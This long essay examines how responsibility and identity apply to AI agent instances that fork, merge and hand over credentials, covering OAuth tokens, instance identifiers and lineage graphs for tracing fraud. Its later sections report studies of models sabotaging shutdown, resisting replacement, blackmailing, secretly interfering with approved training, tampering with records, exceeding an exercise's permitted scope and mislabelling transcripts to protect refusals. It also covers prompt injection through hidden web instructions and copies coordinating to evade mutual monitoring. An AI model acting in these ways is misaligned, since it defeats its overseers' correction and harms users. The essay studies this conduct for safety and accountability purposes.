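Parfit thinks we can separate responsibility, among other relations, from identity. His model is "q-memory", which depends on a past experience as memory does, except that the experience may have been someone else's. He suggests that a person could be "q-responsible" in the same way, but does not develop this. For AI agents, the idea would mean that an instance could be q-responsible for what its ancestors did, whether or not it is the same agent as they were.

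The alternative has a serious flaw. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines a repentant murderer whose brain divides after a road accident, and each half goes into a new body. If only the murderer can deserve punishment for the murder, and identity depends only on physical and psychological facts, then neither of the resulting people is the murderer and neither deserves punishment. This has little practical importance for human beings, but it means that an AI agent could clear its record by forking.

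Holding both people responsible for the murder also creates a problem, which Pummer sets out. If only the left half had survived, the person with that half would have deserved the full punishment. It seems that the mere existence of somebody else can't change what he deserves, so he deserves it when the right half survives too. The same reasoning applies to the person with the right half. The division alone has therefore doubled the total punishment deserved, which many people will find hard to accept.

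The doubling matters much less for the measures people are likely to take against software. If an agent overcharges a customer by $10,000 and then forks, the debt is still $10,000, whichever branch's account pays it. Taking away the right to spend money would affect both branches, but the reason for doing so is that the agent misused that right, and both inherited whatever led to the misuse.

Whether this punishes a copy for something it did not do depends on when the act took place. If the conference agent pays a fraudulent invoice and then forks, both branches descend from the instance that paid, so neither can claim innocence by blaming the other. Someone who thinks an agent deserves punishment only if it is identical to the one that acted will still say that neither branch deserves it, but will then need another way to deal with agents that fork to escape punishment.

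If the hotel branch pays the invoice after the fork, the objection is correct. The flight branch shares an ancestor with the wrongdoer but does not descend from it, and it was looking for flights when the hotel branch paid. Parfit draws this distinction in his footnote about the direction of continuity. Sharing an ancestor may be a sensible test of whether two instances are alike, and so a reason to inspect or pause the flight branch, but it is an unfair rule for assigning blame.

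In a harder, intermediate case, the original plans the fraud and then forks, and only one branch carries it out. Both branches inherited the plan, so both bear some responsibility for the planning, but only one made the payment. If the flight branch dropped the plan, that should count in its favour. To find out, someone would have to read its reasoning, which may not be reliable.

Inherited notes link two instances less strongly than a copied context does. A fresh instance that finds a stolen password in its predecessor's notes did not steal it. If it uses the password, it has done something wrong itself, whether or not it counts as the same agent as its predecessor.

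Descent also becomes less useful when instances merge as well as split. Parfit imagines beings that divide every spring and fuse every autumn. After enough years, everyone alive may descend from everyone who lived before a certain date, so calling someone an ancestor tells us almost nothing. Instances that write to one memory all day may come close to this within hours. Tracing descent would then implicate the whole group, which may be fair if all of them used the stolen password but is plainly unfair to one that refused.

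### Counting agents by their goals

Sorting copies by whom they work for, which is the aim of thin identity, is often enough to decide who pays. If both branches of a fork work for one customer, nobody has to tell them apart. Sorting copies gets difficult when copies of one model work for different people in the same incident, or when someone hides behind many short-lived instances.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough, because the people who make and use agents often can't foresee or watch everything the agents do. They compare relying on it alone to having a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murders but could never punish the employee. Thick identity is meant to solve this problem by dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the unit whose behaviour it is supposed to change.

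Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate the danger of drawing the line between agents in the wrong place. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But suppose both are content as long as at least one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then happily confess to everything and give Betty her money, and a law that treats them as separate people can't deter either. To deter them, the law would have to treat them as one agent and punish both.

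This leads to their principle for counting AI agents, which is to look for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A group of instances counts as one agent if it behaves as though it were pursuing one set of goals in a reasonably rational way, whether or not it is conscious. Whether copies share a goal can depend on whether the goal refers to the particular agent that holds it. Any copy can achieve the goal that the user gets help, but if an agent's goal is that *this very agent* helps the user, a copy's success does not count, just as a friend's climb up Kilimanjaro does not satisfy my wish to climb it.

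On this principle, the two sides of a debate are two agents, at least while they argue, and a new model that takes over the old memory and goals may be the same agent as before. The fork is less clear, because booking hotels and booking flights are different goals but both are parts of planning the conference, and the principle does not specify which level of goal counts.

Arbel and colleagues concede six difficulties. When an agent starts a swarm of copies of itself, the separate bundles, if there are any, are very hard to find. Models from different companies may work together so closely that their makers' names are a poor guide to telling agents apart. An agent's weights, instructions and context may also be replaced bit by bit, like the planks of the ship of Theseus. Some instances last for minutes and others for years, so one rule may not suit them all. Someone copying an agent can copy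 the weights alone, add the instructions or include the whole conversation. Several partial copies may then have a claim to be the original.

The sixth difficulty is that nobody can read an agent's goals off its weights, and behaviour can mislead because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals. This seems the most serious of the six, because if we could see the goals, we could resolve much of the rest by agreeing on definitions. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal form, the algorithmic corporation, that is supposed to make agents sort themselves by their goals, though they do not offer a better way of seeing those goals.

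We may be expecting too tidy an answer, since botanists can describe some plants completely without deciding how many individuals there are. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah, growing from one root system. If someone cuts down one trunk, the others remain standing, so each trunk is an individual in one sense, but in another sense the whole grove is a single organism. Gardeners also graft branches from one apple tree onto the trunk of another, which produces one tree with two sets of genes, rather like a new model running on an old memory.

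The comparison with Pando matters for AI safety because human assumptions can mislead us in two ways. We may credit a single instance with more stable aims than it has, since its behaviour depends so much on context. We may also overlook cooperation between instances that look separate. Copies of one model could coordinate without exchanging a message, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. Designers who set copies to watch one another are assuming that the copies are separate agents, and they should check whether their safety plan still works if that is false. Pando shows only that things can be separate in one respect and united in another, not that copies of a model do cooperate.

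### Where models themselves draw the line

If a model treats its copies as itself, it may behave like the twins who don't mind which of them takes the punishment. There is some evidence that models' behaviour depends on how they regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". The other models did not show this effect. Among the models that already resisted, resistance rose when the prompt said that the computer held the only copy and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the more dramatic wording may also have affected the results.

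In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective, preferences and tools, running separately, and asked whether it was "you, or a different individual". Fewer than 1% of the answers were "me". These models, as their developers released them, almost always identified only with the single running deployment.

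Training easily moved that line. Hao and Ho trained versions of each model on 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges that stated what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The exchanges expressed no wishes and recommended no actions. Afterwards, the versions trained to identify with their weights called the identical deployment "me" in 70% of answers, compared with 80% for the goal versions, 83% for the preference versions and 0% for the instance versions. The family versions did so in 39% of answers and tended to answer that both deployments were parts of one self.

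Hao and Ho also asked whether the model would approve a plan to shut down its deployment, delete its parameters and hand the work to an identical deployment. The released models approved in 47% of their decisions, while the versions whose "self" could exist in several places approved in 74% to 95%. When the replacement was an unrelated model, those versions approved in 13% to 52% of decisions and the released models in 58%. The instance versions rejected both plans nearly every time.

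The models answered hypothetical questions with a fixed choice and took no actions. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with repeated training. One of the released models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision in only 31% of its answers about replacement, so the 47% is an unreliable baseline. Still, most of the shifts are large, and they appeared across five models.

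Given these results, a model's own opinion is a poor way to settle whether two copies are the same agent, since a developer can change that opinion with a modest amount of training. The opinion may still help to predict how a model would respond to a shutdown, though neither view of what counts as the same agent is obviously safer. The instance versions were 52 percentage points more likely than the released models to reject a restart that would end their running process. The versions that accepted replacement by a copy approved a proposal to duplicate their own deployment, for no practical benefit, in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 15% for the released models.

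## What can identifiers and credentials show once instances copy, split and hand over?

A little training can change which copies a model calls "me", so a shop or bank has to rely on identifiers and credentials, not the agent's own answer, to find out which agent it is dealing with. Most identifiers in use name something larger than one running copy, and credentials become less informative each time an instance forks or hands its access to another.

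### What each identifier names

The name an agent gives itself is the easiest identifier to fake. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent accidentally posted under another's name, and an impostor could do so on purpose. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can put any AI system's name into a request to an online service.

An OAuth client identifier is harder to fake. OAuth is a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. The firm behind the application registers it with an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and receives an identifier for it. The identifier names the registered application rather than any one running copy. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) explains that an agent platform registers once and then runs many instances under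 the same identifier, so they appear as a single client to the services they call.

The problem predates AI agents. In a blog post, *Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, McGuinness notes that thousands of workspaces can install one Slack app under one client identifier, and that Slack tells the installations apart with its own identifiers. Registering every instance separately would be unwieldy, since 1,000 hosted agents that each started five short-lived subagents a day would need about 1.8 million registrations a year. It would also keep services from recognizing the application as a whole, which is what the customer approved.

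Workload identities can come closer to identifying the running copy. A workload is a piece of running software, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives it a short-lived signed identifier after checking where it runs, for example under which service account or cloud role. How specific the identifier is depends on how the operator assigns names. If 20 copies run under one service account and the operator names workloads by account, all 20 get the same identifier. The operator can instead give each subagent its own identifier.

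The Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The draft applies existing workload and OAuth standards to agents. A summary by API Evangelist, also titled *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describes the draft as giving each agent exactly one identifier. This rule is sensible but doesn't help much until people agree on what counts as one agent.

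Companies also keep directories of their agents, as they do of their employees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions Microsoft Entra Agent ID as an example of the platforms companies use to identify agents and manage them over their lifetimes. A directory entry can show which agent a company has approved, but it distinguishes two running copies only if the company gives each its own entry.

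Often nobody sets up separate credentials for agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes platforms that host many agents for each customer, perhaps one per chat channel or code repository, and keep some of them for months. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use, so every agent in the installation shares a single credential. Carleton works at Anthropic, but his draft is exploratory and does not represent the company's position.

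He proposes that the platform sign a short-lived statement naming the agent (it lasts five minutes in his example), which the agent exchanges for a token. The identifier in the statement stays the same if someone renames the agent, and no other agent ever receives it. Once an administrator has decided to trust the platform's signature, new agents need no separate set-up. This would distinguish one hosted agent from another, but it might not distinguish successive runs of the same agent, since the identifier is supposed to last as long as the agent does.

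### The discussion at IETF 127

At a joint session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether a client identifier should name a piece of software or one instance of it. Flanagan describes this as an interesting discussion, not as a dispute between two camps. The question had also come up in June, when someone in the OAuth group asked whether they could fold agent identity into WIMSE identities "and be done" (IETF, 2026). According to the same minutes, McGuinness's proposal is somewhat different because it gives an instance and its class separate identifiers.

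There are good reasons to identify both the application and the running instance. Customers approve applications, and companies write their access rules for applications, so the decision to allow a request depends on the application's identity. After an incident, investigators also need to know which instance acted. McGuinness's blog post gives the example of a vendor's planning agent that acts for an employee, Alice, and sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The company's log contains a valid token, Alice's approval and the application's name. It doesn't show which of the vendor's thousands of running instances made the call, whether another instance had started it, or whether the same compromise affects other customers.

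*OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed statement that names one running instance of an application. With this statement, the log in Alice's case would record which subagent made the call and which agent started that subagent. The vendor could then revoke that subagent's access and leave the others running, although tokens the subagent already held might keep working until they expired.

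These proposals are at different stages. WIMSE adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a version under the group's name has since replaced it. The drafts by McGuinness and Carleton are still individual proposals. Flanagan warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that discussion of a proposal in the OAuth group does not mean the group has accepted it as a standard.

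People who want instance identifiers mean different things by "instance". Chan and colleagues count each new history of interaction as a new instance, even if a user only asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer. McGuinness's blog post defines an instance as the running software and excludes user sessions, since one running copy can serve many customers. His draft for AI agents allows an instance to be a session, a task or a runtime. Two logs of the same activity could therefore both contain "instance identifiers" but record different numbers of instances.

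McGuinness's draft requires issuers to give each instance a unique identifier that stays the same for the life of the instance and never passes to another instance that is active or that matters to an audit. An issuer that gave one identifier to a pool of instances would make them indistinguishable again, and the authorisation server could not detect this from the statements it received. The issuer will often be the agent platform, which would then be vouching for its own software. An outside issuer or evidence from secure hardware would give a service more reason to trust the identifier.

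The draft also allows a signed statement to include the instance's main model. If the platform changes that model, the issuer must sign a new statement before the instance can get more tokens. But tokens already issued still name the old model until they expire.

### IDs that record ancestors

The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose are designed for instances that copy and split. Each ID has a two-part identifier, with one part for the AI system and one for the instance. It can also include or link to other information, such as past incidents, and can link to the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

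Under this proposal, an instance keeps its ID when a user reloads a saved conversation, because its past is still relevant to how it will behave. If a conversation branches, each branch gets a new ID linked to the ancestor. If someone combines two instances into a new one while the originals continue, the new instance gets its own ID with links to both. Fine-tuning changes the part of the ID that names the system, since the new version may behave differently.

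The links are most useful when someone spreads a harmful task across many instances. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user starts an agent that creates subagents, possibly with several deployers, and each subagent makes scam phone calls. The telephone company records the ID behind each call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and ask its deployer who was using it. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably find the user without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but it would take longer.

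An ID also has to be hard to forge. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to a service, invent one and claim that a reputable deployer issued it, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. To prevent the third, the deployer has to bind the ID to the instance's output. Even then, a service knows only that the ID is genuine and belongs to that instance. The deployer may have put incorrect information in the ID by mistake.

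### How a token records who acts for whom

Identifiers say who an agent is, but a shop also needs to know whose money it is spending. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from January 2020, provides a way to name both the customer and the agent in one token. For a shopping agent such as Julie's, it could work like this:

1. Julie signs in and approves a purchase. The authorisation server issues a token recording her approval.
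2. The agent sends this token back to the server together with a second one that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token. Its "sub" field, short for subject, names Julie, and its "act" field names the agent as the actor.
4. If the agent starts a subagent to make the payment, the subagent asks for a token of its own. This one still names Julie as the subject, but it names the subagent as the actor and keeps the first agent's entry inside the subagent's.
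5. The shop receives the last token and can record all three names.

If the agent uses Julie's own token, the shop's log records Julie as the buyer of the shoes. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which a malicious web page tricks an agent into exporting a company's customer list at two in the morning, and the log shows an employee making a legitimate export. Darinor thinks most agent software still works this way, even though the standard is several years old.

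McGuinness's draft uses the same kind of chain and requires each new instance to present evidence of its identity when it joins. An instance then can't escape its record by starting subagents, because its entry stays in the chain of every token they obtain this way. The guarantee covers only exchanges that follow the draft's rules. If a1 sends its token to another instance in a message, no exchange takes place and the chain doesn't change.

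Real chains may also pass through systems that don't use OAuth. On an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on cookies or API keys. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that when a chain crosses from one organisation to another, the receiving organisation has to judge authority that someone else issued, usually without an agreement between the two. With the usual tokens, it also can't check for itself that each step only narrowed the authority it received.

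### Tokens that anyone can use and tokens tied to a key

An ordinary OAuth token is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. A *key-bound token* works only for someone who can also use a particular cryptographic key. In one common method, DPoP, the instance holds a private key, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The instance signs a proof with its private key for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

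The table shows what a service learns if a1 has a token for a customer's account and another instance, x, starts using it.

| What a1 does | Can x get a payment made? | What the service can record |
|---|---|---|
| Gives x a bearer token | Yes | The customer and the application, as if a1 had paid |
| Gives x a key-bound token without the key | No | A failed attempt, if the service logs failures |
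| Gives x the token and the key | Yes | a1's key |
| Keeps both and makes payments that x requests | Yes, through a1 | a1's key, with no sign of x |
| Asks the server to let x exchange the token for its own | Only if the server allows it | The customer, x as the actor, and a1 earlier in the chain |

Binding a token to a key therefore prevents some ways of passing the token on, but it doesn't show who gave the orders. The effect of a fork depends on where the key is. If the software copies the key along with the context, both branches can sign and the service can't distinguish them. If the key stays in secure hardware or a separate program, the new branch needs its own key or a signature from whatever holds the old one.

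A key doesn't identify an instance by itself either. Anyone can generate one, and a key's fingerprint in a log helps investigators only if somebody recorded which instance held that key. Short-lived instances may create a new key every time they start. McGuinness proposes using the key to protect the token and a signed statement to name the instance that holds the key. His draft forbids deriving the instance's identifier from the key, because an instance would then look like a new agent whenever it replaced its key, which is routine security practice.

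### Tracing a payment through a lineage graph

A token's chain covers only the handovers that went through an authorisation server. To follow the rest, investigators need the full lineage, which they can draw as a graph with points for people, instances, stored notes and credentials. Five kinds of edge (a line between points) cover most of what matters: *started*, *wrote*, *read*, *passed* and *authorised*. Each edge needs a timestamp. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) similarly aims to let auditors reconstruct the whole chain from a user's intention to the action taken.

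Suppose that a1, in the invented example of fraudulent payments, had a bearer token for its customer's account and sent the money to a false supplier. The payment service reports two fraudulent payments, at 09:10 and 09:40, but its log shows only the token, and the other details come from the deployer's records.

| Time | Event | Edges | Who holds the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The customer asks a1 to buy supplies, and the payment service sends a1 a token | Customer authorised a1; service passed token to a1 | a1 |
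| 09:05 | a1 saves the false supplier's bank details in shared memory | a1 wrote note | a1 |
| 09:10 | First fraudulent payment | | a1 |
| 09:15 | a1 forks, and the new branch a2 receives its whole context, including the token | a1 started a2; a1 passed token to a2 | a1, a2 |
| 09:20 | a3, which works for the same customer, reads the bank details | a3 read note | a1, a2 |
| 09:25 | a1 sends the token to a4, another of the customer's instances | a1 passed token to a4 | a1, a2, a4 |
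| 09:30 | a4 sends the token to x, which runs for another customer | a4 passed token to x | a1, a2, a4, x |
| 09:40 | Second fraudulent payment | | a1, a2, a4, x |

The fork produces two edges because copying the context also copies the token inside it. An investigator who recorded only that a1 started a2 would miss one of the token's holders.

The tracing itself has six steps:

1. Start with the harmful act and note its time, the account and the credential.
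2. Follow the "passed" edges from the instance that first received the credential, and list everyone who held it at that time.
3. Shorten the list with other evidence, such as signed proofs, transcripts or network addresses.
4. Work backwards from each remaining suspect to whatever it had read before the act, who had started it and who had authorised it.
5. Work forwards from the culprit to everything it later started, wrote or passed on, and to anyone who read what it wrote.
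6. Note the source of each edge, because a payment service's signed record is better evidence than an agent's own message about what it did.

Only a1 held the token at 09:10, so the list for that payment has one name. The list for the 09:40 payment has four, and the token alone can't narrow it down. The first payment doesn't prove that a1 also made the second. The deployer's transcripts might show a1 or a2 sending the request. Transcripts may be harder to get for x, which works for someone else and could run on another firm's servers.

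A key-bound token could have shortened the list. If a1 had passed on the token without the key, a4 and x could not have used it themselves. If a1's key had also been outside the context that the fork copied, a2 could not have signed for the payment on its own. The investigators would still have had to check whether a1 made the payment at another instance's request.

Since a3 never held the token, it could not have used it to make either payment. But a3 has the false supplier's bank details, and if it has its own payment token, it could send money to the same account without knowing anything was wrong. This is a good reason to warn the customer and correct the note, but it isn't evidence that a3 took part in the fraud.

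Working backwards from a1 may widen the search. Suppose its transcript shows that at 09:03 it opened a web page with hidden instructions to pay the false supplier. The investigators should then add an edge to the graph showing that a1 read the page, and search for every other instance that read it, including those with no connection to a1.

### What the graph leaves to judgement

If the records are complete and genuine, the graph can show the order of events and who had the means to act. It can also rule out instances, as it does a3 for these payments. Another 16 of the customer's 20 instances have no recorded link to a1, the note or the token, which is a reason to suspect them less, though one of them may have read the same web page.

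The graph is much weaker evidence about why something happened. An edge shows that a1 read the web page, not that the page caused the payment, since a1 may already have intended to pay. The transfer of a token also doesn't show what the recipient understood. The second customer may have told x to steal from the first, or x may have received the token in a message that described it as a valid means of payment.

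The customer authorised a1 to buy supplies, which may or may not have allowed a1 to share the work with a4. The customer did not authorise x, either directly or through another agent, yet x could spend the customer's money. A graph that recorded only the movement of the token would not show this lack of permission. Even when every step from the customer to an agent is authorised, someone has to decide whether "buy supplies" covers what the agent bought.

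The investigators can use the graph without deciding whether a2 is the same agent as a1. It shows that a2 inherited a1's memory of the first payment but did not exist when a1 made that payment.

According to Blycha and colleagues, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it technical access, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave it access had the right to do so. A lineage graph would supply evidence for those questions, but a court would still have to answer them.

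### Missing and false links

A user can easily avoid leaving a link between instances by opening a new one and pasting in the old conversation. The new instance then has the same information but no recorded ancestor. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could look for similar text across one user's instances, but they recommend such an invasive measure only where the stakes are high. The search would fail if the user moved the text to another deployer, unless the two firms compared their customers' conversations.

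A deployer can miss a merger for the same reason. A user might run two instances and write a program that combines their answers. The deployer sees two ordinary conversations and cannot tell that a third system depends on both.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a deployer. That person then controls the logs and can delete them, invent them or never keep any. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service that would issue IDs for such agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would let honest users get IDs, but an ID is weak evidence of what is running on a stranger's computer. McGuinness's draft acknowledges a similar limit for agents on users' own machines, where the issuer vouches for the account and the key but not for the integrity of the computer.

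If services refused all agents without IDs, they would shut out people who run open models for ordinary reasons. Chan and colleagues prefer to let such agents in and limit how fast they can make requests, at least for now. A service might reasonably demand more for large payments or phone calls to strangers.

Stolen identifiers can be worse than missing ones because they implicate somebody else. Someone who steals a customer's login to an agent platform may be able to start new instances with genuine identifiers that all point to the victim. McGuinness therefore wants platforms to tie each signed statement to the session in which the customer started the agent, and to keep careful records of the statements they issue. Chan and colleagues warn that people may trust IDs too much and accuse users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They also think an ID should not be the only evidence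 in an investigation.

Owners may lend out their IDs too. An agent with a good record could buy something and pass it to another agent that the shop would have refused, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. The ID would correctly name the buyer, but the shop would learn nothing about the agent that ended up with the goods.

### Why free new identities defeat records kept per instance

If all the links were accurate and every instance had an ID with a record of its past conduct, shops could refuse instances with bad records. That would give customers a reason to keep their agents honest, but customers could also escape a bad record by deleting the instance and starting a blank one. The links ensure that a fork keeps its history, but a blank instance has no ancestor to inherit a record from.

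Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for human traders on the internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players from a large population repeatedly meet in random pairs. In each meeting, a player gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Players can see the record attached to a partner's name, and can take a new name for free at any time. They also occasionally make mistakes.

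If names were permanent, the prospect of a bad record could keep most players honest. When players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so the only penalty for cheating is losing whatever better treatment established players get. Substantial cooperation is still possible if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a record, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in their model can do much better. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because others can't tell them from cheats who have changed their names.

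Suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating a shop, and a good record is worth $500 to the customer who owns the agent. If the agent's identity is permanent, cheating would sacrifice the $500 record for $50. But if the customer can replace that identity for free and shops treat newcomers the same as established agents, cheating gains $50 and costs nothing. Shops can make cheating unprofitable by imposing at least $50 worth of deposits, delays or low spending limits on every new agent, including the honest ones.

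This burden is likely to be heavier for AI agents than for people. Human traders pay their dues once and may then keep a good reputation for years, whereas many instances exist for only a few minutes and would be newcomers the whole time. If each of the purchasing assistant's 5,000 instances had to pay $50 in dues, the total would be $250,000, and the next set of instances would have to pay again.

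The obvious response is to attach the record to something that lasts longer and is harder to replace, such as the customer's account or the deployer. This also lets an honest customer's new instances benefit from the good conduct of earlier ones. But accounts can be easy to create too. Chan and colleagues, in their work on infrastructure for agents, mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by creating many fake accounts to stream music he had made with software. Keeping records by account would not have stopped him unless Spotify had also made it hard to create many accounts.

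Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to do this. An entry fee makes a new name expensive, so others can trust newcomers from the start, but it also keeps out honest people who expect to gain little. Alternatively, an issuer can give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. With suitable cryptography, the issuer can enforce this limit without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to go to the person or firm behind them, because software can produce new instances without limit. The issuer would need to check that each applicant is a real person or firm that doesn't already have a pseudonym.

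### The privacy cost of linking agents to people

Checks of this kind collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan is particularly concerned that services could combine what they learn from a person's agents. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions could reveal that she needs a flight suitable for a medical condition, has little money, and wants to attend a job interview without her employer finding out.

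McGuinness's draft points out that, even without a name, anyone who sees an instance's identifier can link all the requests that instance makes during its life. It recommends that platforms keep an instance only for the task or session it serves, and that they avoid identifiers that follow a user from one part of life to another. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes a record of past conduct almost useless. A shop that sees a new identifier every time can't tell whether it has dealt with the same customer before, which is exactly when pseudonyms that are easy to replace cause trouble.

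The family links have a similar drawback. An investigator can use them to find everything a fraudulent agent started, but an advertiser or a government with the same access could find out everything a customer's agents had been doing. Chan and colleagues also worry that firms will add more personal information to IDs because it helps predict fraud, and then unfairly refuse service to some groups of people.

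In most transactions, nobody needs to see the whole graph. Flanagan notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority to act without learning who granted it. A shop might receive proof that a payment is within an approved limit and that the agent acts for a real person, while the deployer or an independent intermediary keeps the customer's name. A public register of agents would go further, but would not necessarily have to include customers' names.

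The intermediary could reveal the name if the agent did harm. Chan and colleagues compare the intermediary to an internet provider, which keeps its subscribers' details private but can hand them over in a criminal investigation. This arrangement is better than publishing the name with every purchase, but it creates a store of names that thieves can steal and governments can demand. It also gives up some of the protection in Friedman and Resnick's scheme, where the issuer itself can't connect a pseudonym to a person. With an untraceable pseudonym, however, a shop could refuse a known cheat but wouldn't know whom to ask for the money.

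## Does one copy's misconduct predict what the others will do?

A lineage graph shows which instances had the means to make a fraudulent payment, but a deployer can't use it to predict whether the next fraud will involve an unrelated customer. That depends on how similarly the copies behave. Shutting down a whole model or deployment prevents harm only if the other copies are likely to commit fraud too; otherwise, it just interrupts people's work.

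Call this likelihood *q*, the chance that another customer's instances will cause the same harm during the freeze, given that one customer's instances did. For that to happen, the other instances must meet the same kind of situation before the freeze ends (with probability *e*), and they must then act in the same way (with probability *p*). Roughly, then:

q ≈ e × p

Suppose hidden instructions on a web page hijacked a1, the instance that sent fraudulent payments in the invented example. If nine in ten copies that open the page would obey the instructions, but only one customer in a thousand will have an instance that opens it during the freeze, q is about 0.09%.

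Copies can behave alike because they have the same weights, and therefore the same tendencies from training. In that case, everyone who uses the model is at risk. They can also behave alike because a deployment gives them the same instructions, tools and permissions, which puts the customers of that product at risk. Finally, one copy can send another a message containing a password, a plan or a false belief, which puts only the people whose instances read it at risk.

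### The same situation, many times

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models acting as agents inside fictional companies. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. At a rate that high, one copy's conduct predicts the next copy's very well, at least in the same scenario.

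One copy's misconduct is a poor guide to how later versions will behave. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic came to believe Claude's blackmail threats originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that the company said it had removed the behaviour from newer models.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues followed up in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) with new scenarios, running each one 20 times per model. An AI auditor simulated the surroundings, so the wording varied between runs of the same scenario. In one scenario, an AI research agent objected to a training run that its team had already approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most of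 them sometimes interfered openly.

Another scenario put the agent on the laptop of a startup founder who wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The GPT-5.5 runs differed so much that a deployer who had seen only one would have had a badly wrong idea of the rest. In one, the agent altered the file as the founder asked. In another, it refused to send investors a misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then leaked what it had found to a lawyer and warned the investors without the founder's knowledge.

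Twenty runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. By the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, and 0 out of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 16%.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a larger test, with 150 runs per model. It used a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The figure was 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. All the internet services and victims were simulated.

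Mythos 5 also did real damage in a similar exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Given one such run, another picked at random from the remaining 42 had an 8 in 42 (19%) chance of also going beyond scope.

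Good conduct in a single run can be just as misleading. An internal Anthropic research model broke into outside systems during an exercise, then recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking it. When researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

### How much one instruction can change

Lynch and colleagues also kept the weights fixed and changed a single sentence of the instructions. They asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's orders, such as orders to help with a system for monitoring citizens. The right label was "non-compliant", and the standard instructions said that training would use this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Many Claude models gave the wrong label, and some reasoned openly that the right one would train away a refusal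 they approved of. When the sentence instead said that training would discourage whatever the judge labelled "compliant", the errors mostly disappeared.

Anthropic's September assessment used a similar method on transcripts of real incidents. Researchers cut off a transcript just before a harmful step, edited the text and let the model continue. The table shows how often the misconduct occurred before and after each edit.

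| Model and misconduct | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, wrong label | Which label training would discourage | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Opus 4.8, wrong label | Which label training would discourage | 74.4% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5, continues beyond the exercise | Added a reminder of the permitted systems as the latest message | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5, continues beyond the exercise | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
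| Opus 4.7, accesses a real company's site | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 69% | 67% |
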